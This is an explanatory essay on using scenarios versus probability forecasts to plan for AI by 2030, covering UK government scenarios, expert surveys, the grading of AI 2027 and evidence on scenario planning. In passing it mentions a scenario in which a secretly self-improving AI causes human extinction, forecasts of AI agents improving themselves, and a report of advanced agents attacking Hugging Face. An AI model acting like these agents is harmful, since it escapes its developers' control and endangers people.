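The argument is correct, but forecasters don't claim that a probability removes uncertainty. Someone who puts 30% on an outcome is stating how uncertain she is. A better objection is that the numbers are too unreliable to be useful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Disagreement between the experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. If one expert gives Take-Off 5% and another gives it 60%, the average of 32.5% describes neither view.

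Assigning probabilities is also technically difficult because the office says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and the world could move from one to another. If Augmented Growth turned into Transformation Economy in mid-2030, both would have happened, so the probabilities of the five scenarios would not have to add up to 100%. Anyone who wanted to assign them would first have to make the scenarios mutually exclusive, for example by asking which one fits best on 31 December 2030.

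*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sorts experts' views into three broad positions and advises decision-makers to test their strategy against several scenarios instead of relying on one. An official who follows this advice can look for plans that work in every scenario, and she may not need probabilities to judge those plans.

### The case for numbers

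The value of most plans depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a programme costs £400 million, would prevent £4 billion of damage in Take-Off, and would be useless in the other four scenarios. It is worth the money only if the probability of Take-Off is above 10%. An official deciding whether to fund it is therefore judging, at least implicitly, whether the probability is that high. Forecasters would rather she wrote down her estimate so that colleagues could dispute it.

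The word "plausible" is too vague to replace a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls all four classes of OECD scenario plausible by 2030, from stalled to accelerating progress. One reader could take that to mean at least 3% each and another about 25% each, and they would prepare for very different things.

Scenario writers also can't avoid judging likelihood. They do it when they rule out implausible combinations, and the Government Office for Science does it again in its key findings. It expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated, and says that AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030. The first finding suggests that the office considers a wide-open market less likely than a concentrated one. The office therefore gives rough probabilities for parts of its scenarios but not for the whole scenarios. This is defensible,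 because a whole scenario can't be more probable than its least probable part.

### The conjunction rule

The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. Probability theorists call this the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The second factor is at most 1, so multiplying by it can only leave the result unchanged or make it smaller.

In simplified form, a scenario like Slow Burn has five elements: AI progress slows, firms give AI little autonomy, AI shares crash, populist parties campaign against AI, and cyber defences hold. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The whole scenario is then unlikely, even though each element is likely.

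Good scenario writers choose elements that support one another, which makes the whole scenario more probable. If the first element has a 70% chance and each of the four later ones has a 90% chance given those before it, the scenario has a probability of about 46% (0.7 × 0.9⁴). That probability cannot exceed the first element's 70%, however well the others fit, and it is zero if any two elements contradict each other.

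People often judge a detailed scenario more probable than a less detailed version of it, although adding details can't make a scenario more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman named Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world affairs. In 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, because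 the invasion gave a reason for the break.

Scenario writers give reasons of this kind throughout their scenarios. The crash in Slow Burn explains why AI companies stop building stronger models, which makes the slowdown feel more likely than if it were simply stated. A reader who finishes a well-written scenario should therefore lower her estimate of how likely it is, or at least return to the estimate she had before reading it.

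A low probability is not a reason to reject a scenario, because any detailed description of 2030 has a tiny probability, including whichever one turns out to be true. A fair comparison is between similarly detailed scenarios, or between the general types they represent. "AI progress slows and firms use AI cautiously" might warrant a probability of 20% even if the full text of Slow Burn warrants far less than 1%.

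Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 that gives dates for AI progress from 2025 to 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but saw value in working through a specific hypothesis even if that particular one is unlikely.

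### A workshop that used both methods

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that combined scenarios with forecasts. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, and experts named developments that would make each more likely. Around 20 participants then forecast government policies, agreements between companies, and dangerous developments in AI.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 |
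|---|---|
| The Pause Perdures | Society has chosen to stop AI at roughly the level people then expected of GPT-5, and enforces the limit |
| Gatekeeper | An international body controls the only superintelligent system and prevents rivals |
| Accelerando, Diminuendo | People have handed decisions to many competing AI systems, and the human population is falling |
| Crash on Takeoff | A company's secret attempt at self-improving AI has led to human extinction |

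Most of the questions were conditional. Participants estimated a 90% chance that AI agents would improve themselves repeatedly if nobody restricted their access to the underlying models, and a 67% chance if a government did. They gave such a restriction a 7% chance of coming into force by 2027. A campaigner can use these estimates to work out how much difference she could make. If she raised the chance of the restriction from 7% to 27%, the overall chance of repeated self-improvement would fall by 4.6 percentage points (0.20 × 0.23).

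Readers can also use the numbers to check the workshop's conclusions, which they couldn't do with prose alone. Participants gave a 5% chance to both this restriction and a ban on releasing powerful models openly, and a 60% chance to self-improvement if both were in force. That leaves 2% for the access restriction alone. For the overall chance of self-improvement to be 67%, the chance with only the access restriction must be about 85%, slightly below the 90% with no restriction. By these figures, most of the benefit comes from having both policies, although the summary presents the access restriction as potentially very effective by itself. The 85% is imprecise because of rounding, and medians from small groups don't have to fit together exactly.

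The report on the workshop gives no probability for any of the four worlds, but one of its forecasts implies an upper limit on the probability of Crash on Takeoff. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was 2%. That includes the extinction in Crash on Takeoff, so participants who agreed with the median could not have given the scenario more than 2%.

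Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. The label "moderate AI catastrophe" could also mislead. Participants gave such an event an 80% chance by 2030, but a disaster qualified if one minister or security adviser from a permanent member of the UN Security Council publicly expressed concern about it.

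In one forecast, participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027. Open-weight models were well past that level by 2026, so the forecast can already be scored. Its Brier score is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.

### What the expert panel was asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP, seems to offer probabilities for whole levels of AI progress, which the workshop left out. Its members considered three scenarios for 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, it outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Moderate progress lies between the two.

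The institute at first reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question instead asked what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

The share of experts expected to call AI progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability that it will be rapid. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect her colleagues to disagree about what they have seen, with 23% calling it rapid. Another might think the evidence in 2030 will be so clear that everyone will agree, and see a 23% chance that they will agree on rapid progress. Both would give 23% as the expected share, but only the second expert's figure is also a probability of rapid progress.

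According to a comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute agreed to correct the wording. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The figure is still somewhat informative, because an expert who thought rapid progress nearly impossible would not expect almost a quarter of the panelists to report it.

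*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a later survey that asked directly how likely each of three similar scenarios was. On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid progress scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel that experts expected to choose it | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Probability from economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |

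The 49% and 47% are what remains after subtracting the other figures. The rows come from different people answering different questions, so they don't show that economists are more sceptical than AI experts. Respondents in both surveys had to pick the closest scenario, so a complete stall would count as slow progress.

These numbers would be of limited help to our official because the three scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents were told that regulation or social norms could delay its use. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy assume the same capability, so she can't use a probability for moderate progress to judge which of them to expect. In the economists' survey, experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they differed on how fast AI would improve.

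Conditional forecasts estimate what would happen in each scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts expected the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. They put the chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. A police force can use the cybercrime figures to see how much of its problem depends on the pace of AI progress, even if it has no view on which scenario is more likely.

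In METR's pilot survey *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) predicted whether AI progress would speed up and how that would affect society, given various hypothetical results from tests of AI systems. If one of those results later appears, readers can look up what the forecasters expected to follow.

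### How the 2023 British worlds have fared

The Government Office for Science warned in its first report that parts of its scenarios might soon become dated. Three years later, each scenario partly resembles the world.

| 2023 scenario | What fits events up to late 2026 | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Uptake is uneven | AI improved fast, and investment grew |
| AI "Wild West" | Strong open-weight models exist, many of them Chinese | The best systems are much more than moderately capable |
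| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A few firms control the leading systems | The systems are general, not narrow, and evidence that they have caused job losses is thin |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | General systems are spreading and are hard to evaluate | Only about a quarter of British firms use AI |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced agents have caused serious incidents | The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a closed developer, not an open-source one |

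AI Disappoints, the scenario in which AI improves more slowly than many expected and investors look elsewhere, has matched events least well. The office wrote in its 2026 report that capabilities had "advanced dramatically" and that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. A crash before 2030 could still disappoint investors, but AI would keep the capabilities it already has.

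None of the other four scenarios has clearly failed, and it is hard to say what failure would look like. The office expected the real future to combine elements of all its scenarios. Almost any future would do that, so events can't count against the claim.

The key findings in the 2023 report are easier to check. The office thought a few large companies were likely to dominate the most advanced AI over the next few years, and they did. But a few companies already dominated it in 2023, and a forecast of no change is usually the easiest kind to get right. The office also said that highly capable open-source systems could emerge. They have, but because the office said only that this could happen, the forecast would have been equally correct if they hadn't.

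The office's revisions suggest that its first set of scenarios placed the low case for 2030 too low. Three years later, the office entirely rewrote the evidence behind the uncertainties and raised the bottom of the capability scale considerably. The scenario with the weakest progress had been AI Disappoints, in which AI had improved "somewhat" since the early 2020s, but it is now Slow Burn, in which AI writes nearly all code.

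The office kept the list of uncertainties broadly the same, however, because it judged that they still captured the main unknowns. This is the best evidence in favour of the 2023 exercise, since it suggests that the questions about capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics remained relevant even though the answers quickly became outdated. The evidence would be stronger if it came from an outside judge, because the office was assessing its own work.

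### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 gives critics much more to check because its story is full of dates and quantities. In early 2026, its authors graded its predictions for 2025.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
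| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months, by the authors' estimate |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) converts each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench score would rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5, about a fifth as much. Across categories, progress averaged roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would be capable but unreliable, although it admitted that at least one was already true when published.

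In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, the same events would happen between about 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

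The headline figure depends on choices the authors made after seeing the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so they averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for the coding time horizon depends on which trajectory is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of the story's central trajectory, which is the better test of the reasoning. It was only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the originally published graph, which contained an error, but that comparison is the fairer test of what readers were told.

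Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, graded the story again in August 2026 and put the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure. This doesn't show that AI progress sped up, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had turned out badly. They also reported two clear misses. They found no sign that China's government had brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a priority, as it does in the story by mid-2026. Their largest error was on how much the public cares about AI. They wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure this, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but a forecast is harder to prove wrong if forecasters can replace a measure after a bad result.

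Using a single pace is also valid only if events follow the same course as the scenario, just faster or slower. That assumption is reasonable for revenue or test scores but makes little sense for politics, because a Chinese decision to centralise AI can't be 75% complete before anyone has made it. The authors do check whether events are taking a different course, but they rely on their own judgement to do so.

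Even so, a pace below 1 is consistent with the doubts of Lifland, who had expected AI to outperform human coders around 2030, later than in the story. It gave Kokotajlo more reason to change his mind, because his own median had set the story's timeline. By early 2026, he expected full coding automation in 2029.

Kokotajlo had also published a story with dated predictions in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but lists several errors. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected had not happened. The post's writer also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and people remember the 2021 forecast partly because it did well. Kokotajlo predicted the chip restrictions and the Diplomacy result too late, whereas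 in *AI 2027* he mostly expected things to happen faster than they did, so his record doesn't show a constant bias that readers could correct for.

### Making undated worlds testable

AI 2027 can be scored because it states what would happen, how much of it, and by when. The British scenarios include dates, such as the 2028 crash in Slow Burn, but describe most outcomes in words like "considerable" or "significant". The office also never claimed that the crash would happen, so if AI shares held up in 2028, Slow Burn would look less likely but would not be a failed forecast.

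The office could make its scenarios testable without assigning them probabilities. It would need to choose indicators that differ between scenarios and are measured before 2030, and fix the thresholds in advance. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Indicator at the end of 2028 | Threshold | Scenario it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best closed and open-weight models | Over 12 months | Transformation Economy over Open Frontier |
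| Share of AI decisions in large firms that no person approves | Over half | Transformation Economy over Augmented Growth |
| AI investment by the largest technology firms | 30% below its peak | Slow Burn over the rest |
| Shared safety tests for advanced AI | In force in all Five Eyes countries | Augmented Growth over Transformation Economy |

Suppose experts think the gap between closed and open-weight models has an 80% chance of exceeding 12 months in a world heading for Transformation Economy, and a 10% chance in one heading for Open Frontier. If the gap exceeds 12 months, the odds shift eightfold towards Transformation Economy. A reader who had considered the two equally likely would now favour Transformation Economy by 8 to 1. One who had favoured Open Frontier by 4 to 1 would now favour Transformation Economy by 2 to 1. The two readers still disagree about the odds, but both have learned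 from the same event without the office having to say which world it expected.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, worked with Metaculus when it published two AI scenarios to open forecasting questions on the main milestones in each. It also offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments, which rewarded good arguments but not accurate forecasts.

Benchmark scores are poor indicators for distinguishing some views about when human-level AI will arrive, even though new scores appear every month. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. It also pointed out that someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late because she thinks high scores mean little. A record score would not change her mind. She and an optimist would need an indicator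 for which they predict different values, such as the number of firms that let AI pay invoices without approval.

Even a good indicator can fail to capture the kind of event it was meant to track. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because the models were already public. Someone who had predicted that governments would soon intervene was broadly right but got no credit. This is a good reason to attach several indicators to each scenario.

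## Whether scenarios improve decisions

The Government Office for Science wrote its scenarios to help officials make policy. They would have been worth writing if they led to better decisions, even if none of them resembled the real 2030. The office recommends three exercises, and researchers have tested similar ones on students, transport planners and political experts, with mixed results.

### Backcasting, stress-testing and shocks

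Backcasting starts from a future that officials want and works back to the present. Suppose a health minister wants every patient in 2030 to get test results within a day, without the health service depending on one AI supplier. Her officials might conclude that two suppliers must be under contract by 2029, that hospitals therefore need a common record format by 2028, and that the format needs a budget in 2027. The office asks officials to separate the steps that Britain controls from those it can only influence. It hopes that drawing up the resulting roadmap will free officials from planning only around today's problems.

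Stress-testing starts with a draft or existing policy. Officials identify what in each of the five worlds would help or hinder the policy, work out who would gain or lose, and decide what to change now. A policy is robust if it does acceptably well in all or most of the worlds.

The third exercise tests plans against shocks. A policy that officials expect to work could fail. For example, the government and leading AI companies might agree on safety checks, then discover that nobody can test a general system in all its uses. A trend could stop, such as the ability of big technology companies to catch up quickly with any rival that gets ahead. An unexpected event could occur, even a welcome one, such as worldwide support for shared safety standards. The office describes shocks as low-probability events, but that description doesn't fit the failed checks well, because the office also expects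 AI to become harder to evaluate as it becomes more capable.

In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) argues that official risk assessments should state openly that surprises are possible, because people routinely see the future as a continuation of the past. He proposes scenario planning as a way to imagine those surprises.

### Choosing by regret

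Suppose a hospital trust has two plans for its paperwork. Under the staffing plan, it hires more medical secretaries and gives them AI assistants. Under the automation plan, it rebuilds bookings, records and letters around AI systems that work alone. Managers score each plan out of 10 at three levels of AI capability. A plan's regret at each level is how far its score falls below the best plan's score, so a plan that scores 1 where the other scores 4 has a regret of 3.

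| AI capability | Staffing plan: score | Automation plan: score | Staffing plan: regret | Automation plan: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Worst case | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Under a common rule called minimax regret, managers choose the plan whose worst regret is smallest. Here that is the automation plan, with a worst regret of 3 compared with 6 for the staffing plan. If the managers leave out the highest level because it seems far-fetched, the automation plan's worst regret is still 3 but the staffing plan's falls to 0, so the rule now favours the staffing plan even though the scores are the same.

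The choice of plan also depends on the decision rule. A cautious manager who compared worst scores instead of worst regrets would choose the staffing plan, because its lowest score is 2 and the automation plan's is 1.

Neither rule uses probabilities, which appeals to planners who distrust numbers. But leaving out a level has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and under minimax regret, a level that is included can determine the choice however unlikely it is. With probabilities, if all the remaining probability were on the middle level, the automation plan would have the higher average score once the highest level's probability passed 14%. If the remainder were all on the lowest level, the threshold would be 33%. Managers who can't agree on an exact probability for the highest level might still agree that it is above 33% or below 14%.

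A stress test can also lead to a better plan. Suppose the managers design a phased plan that automates one department at a time and scores 3, 4 and 6. Its regrets are 1, 1 and 2, so its worst regret is lower than that of either other plan, even though it isn't the best plan at any level. If the managers then leave out the lowest level, in which AI disappoints, they have less reason to be cautious, because the automation plan's worst regret falls to 1 while the phased plan's stays at 2.

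### The health department's three worlds

When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's scenarios, it took high AI capability as given instead of treating it as an uncertainty. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios with the least capable AI.

The department reasoned that the strategic question for health and care is how the UK deploys, governs and captures value from advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. It judged the three worlds most useful for examining pressures on the whole system, and extended each further into the future to make the conditions more extreme. It then looked at what each world would mean for the health system, the care system, patients, staff and equity. Clinicians, regulators, academics and others said in interviews whether the worlds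 were credible and complete, and the department revised them in response.

The department's reason for dropping two of the five worlds doesn't justify the choice. Advanced AI exists in all five, since even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and matches a competent assistant at well-scoped tasks. The dropped worlds differ from the other three in how much a hospital can rely on it. Concentrating on hard cases is still a reasonable way to use limited time, and AI progress up to 2026 gave the department grounds to expect capable systems.

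Without the Slow Burn scenario, the department could no longer test a plan against several problems that would matter to a hospital. In that scenario, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and many start-ups collapse after 2028, perhaps including one that runs a hospital's booking system. AI also displaces few health workers, so a plan to save money by cutting staff would fall short.

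The department meant to explore adoption as one of its uncertainties, but the three remaining worlds score 4, 5 and 4 for it. The department could still compare kinds of heavy use, such as building British systems or depending on a foreign platform. It couldn't examine what happens if hospitals buy AI and staff hardly use it.

Losing Open Frontier also weakened the test of whether Britain should build its AI or buy it, another question the department cared about. In Open Frontier, a hospital could most easily avoid depending on a single company, because open-weight models nearly match closed ones and many suppliers compete. The remaining worlds score 3, 1 and 2 for distribution and access. A plan to build British systems might look more valuable in those worlds than in one with plenty of alternatives.

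The department examined the effects on its workforce but did not include labour displacement in its list of uncertainties. Job losses elsewhere could matter a great deal to a department short of care workers, because the Government Office for Science expects some of the people displaced in the Transformation Economy scenario to move into care work at lower wages.

The published case study describes the process but does not mention any policy that the department changed as a result. It shows that officials can adapt the scenarios to their own field, but it does not show that patients will be better off.

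*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a scenario set from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), could bias a policy test in a similar way because it leaves out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. An official who used it to test a policy of allowing such models would find large-scale misuse in every scenario that included them, so the policy would probably fail before she had examined its merits.

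### Do scenarios make experts less sure of themselves?

Consultants often recommend scenario planning as a cure for overconfidence. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on how it affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two had measured confidence, with opposite results. In 1993, Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as profit margins. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, a sign of lower confidence. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who read scenarios were more confident than a control group who did not. The results could differ because Schoemaker had no control group or because his students knew more about what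 they were forecasting.

Phadnis and colleagues then studied working experts, including company owners, transport executives and government planners. American transport agencies had invited them to one-day workshops on which roads, ports and railways to build over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the types of organisation in each group. The experts gave their advice on each investment, and their confidence in that advice, three times: before seeing any scenario, after working through their own, and after hearing from the other groups.

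Experts' average confidence hardly changed. At a workshop for an ocean port, it was 81.1% before they considered all the scenarios and 81.4% after, even though 198 of the 285 judgements had changed. At a state transport department, 55% of judgements changed, but the share held with high certainty was 46% before and after. The overall figures hide these changes because some experts became surer and others less sure.

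The scenario that an expert worked with affected how she changed her mind. At the port, experts who changed their judgement of an investment became more favourable 63% of the time when their group considered it useful in its scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time when their group considered it wasteful. Across all changed judgements, 47% became more favourable and 53% less favourable. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% for experts overall.

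These results fit the worry about the health department, since experts who consider a narrow set of scenarios may come to favour whatever suits those scenarios. But the results are less conclusive than they appear from the percentages. The experts who changed their minds had also voted on which investments counted as useful or wasteful, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent. There was also no control group that spent the day discussing transport without scenarios, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice for their real plans. Some people would have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again.

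### Better choices, by what measure?

Researchers usually judge a planning method by signs of better decision-making, such as resistance to misleading wording or a willingness to abandon a failing strategy. They can rarely judge the method by outcomes, because luck and outside events affect those too.

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an operation that 90% of patients survive sounds better than one that kills 10%. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. This makes the finding on decision quality weaker than the one on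 bias, because people who enjoyed a method may overrate what they did with it.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared how scenarios and forecasts affect decisions. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, and the tool presented that uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainties.

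This is good evidence that the presentation affects the choice. Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how reliable the forecast is. A robust strategy usually gives up some benefit in the most likely case. For the hospital, that case is the middle level, where the phased plan scores 4 and the staffing plan scores 5. If the forecast is reliable, giving up that benefit achieves very little.

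Phadnis and colleagues found a similar shift at a workshop for a federal transport agency, where 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% after it, while one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23% of choices. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert had given 13 of them, so it overstated how certain the result was. The result also doesn't show that waiting was wise. Many American roads were in poor condition at the time, so the experts may have had good reason to want building to start.

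Governments also need to abandon policies that have stopped working. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) studied this problem with a business game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined several futures were more likely to switch to the winning strategy, apparently because the exercise helped them believe in it. The benefit depended on players' earlier performance, so the exercise may not help every official equally.

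Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may have more money and time for scenario planning. Most other evidence comes from individual cases. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compared one successful exercise with one that failed. Such a comparison can suggest causes but can't show how often the method works. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls success stories of this kind "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint". *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, 2023) still described a pressing need for evidence that such tools work.

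### Probabilities that added up to 158%

Imagining scenarios can make forecasts less accurate, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found when he scored political experts' forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked some of the experts to imagine ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. According to a summary by the economics website Econlib (2006), their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada totalled 158%. The forecasts became less accurate because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that never happened.

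Imagining each path in detail apparently made it seem more likely, much as adding a plausible detail leads people to break the conjunction rule. Dividing each probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% but wouldn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert assigns probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% to four outcomes, then raises them to 60%, 50%, 26% and 22% after the exercise. Rescaling gives 38%, 32%, 16% and 14%. Her probability for the most likely outcome is now 12 points lower than it was at the start, only because the exercise raised her other estimates by a larger proportion.

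Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, were usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who hold to one big theory. The foxes' probabilities more closely matched how often events happened, and they were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Yet the scenario exercise did the most damage to the forecasts of foxes who specialised in the country under discussion. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities, and their forecasts were damaged less. A government that invites open-minded specialists to a scenario workshop may therefore be choosing the people whose probability estimates the workshop will distort most.

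Scenarios can still be useful for stress-testing, because an official can ask how a plan would fare in Take-Off without estimating how likely Take-Off is. But when she later decides how much to spend on preventing it, the story will be fresh in her mind and may distort her estimate of its likelihood. She could guard against this by writing down probabilities for a complete set of outcomes before the workshop and explaining any later changes.

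Training may help too. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting programme that Tetlock helped lead, gave its forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, the scenario course covered best and worst cases but also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Tetlock's experts had imagined the futures without this training. Collins calls the programme's training a rare case of people's judgement improving after they were taught about their biases.

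### When AI can replace every job

A scenario seems to have changed the questions people asked at a 2026 workshop, as well as their answers. Fathom, an American non-profit, organised the three-day meeting of policymakers, technologists, business and faith leaders, labour advocates and security experts, and describes it in *The Ashby Workshops* (2026). In one exercise, participants had to respond to a world in which AI could effectively replace every job by 2030. They arrived thinking about programmes such as unemployment insurance, retraining and a universal basic income. By the end, Fathom reports, they were asking what human participation in the economy is for. Fathom suggests that this shift may be the exercise's most important insight.

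The change makes sense given the assumption. Unemployment insurance supports people until they find another job, and retraining prepares them for one, so neither works as intended if AI can do every job. The exercise may have helped participants notice that their usual remedies depended on work being available, which would be useful to a minister with a large retraining budget.

But the transport workshops also give reason to expect this, since the experts there moved towards whatever suited their scenario. If the organisers had assumed that AI could replace a tenth of jobs, participants might have left with detailed ideas about retraining. Their new question is therefore weak evidence about whether governments should prepare for a world without work.

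The account is weak evidence of better decisions for other reasons too. It comes from the organiser, who has an interest in the event's success. Fathom doesn't say how many participants changed their questions, and it gives no before-and-after measurements. There was no comparison group, so an ordinary lecture on AI and jobs might have had the same effect. The workshops took place under the Chatham House Rule, which encourages people to speak freely but makes it hard for outsiders to check the account with participants.

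Even a careful survey of participants would not show whether the exercise improved their decisions, because considering a deeper question can lead to a worse decision. An official who returns to her department preoccupied with the purpose of work might neglect an unemployment system that will need repair in almost any version of 2030. To find out, someone would have to track what participants did differently after they returned to work.

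A government could run a better test cheaply. It could take 40 teams that are already drafting policies on AI, choose 20 at random to stress-test their drafts against the scenarios, and give the other 20 the same facts in an ordinary briefing and the same amount of time. Assessors who didn't know which teams had used the scenarios would then judge the finished policies, including how well each would work in a new scenario that neither group had seen.
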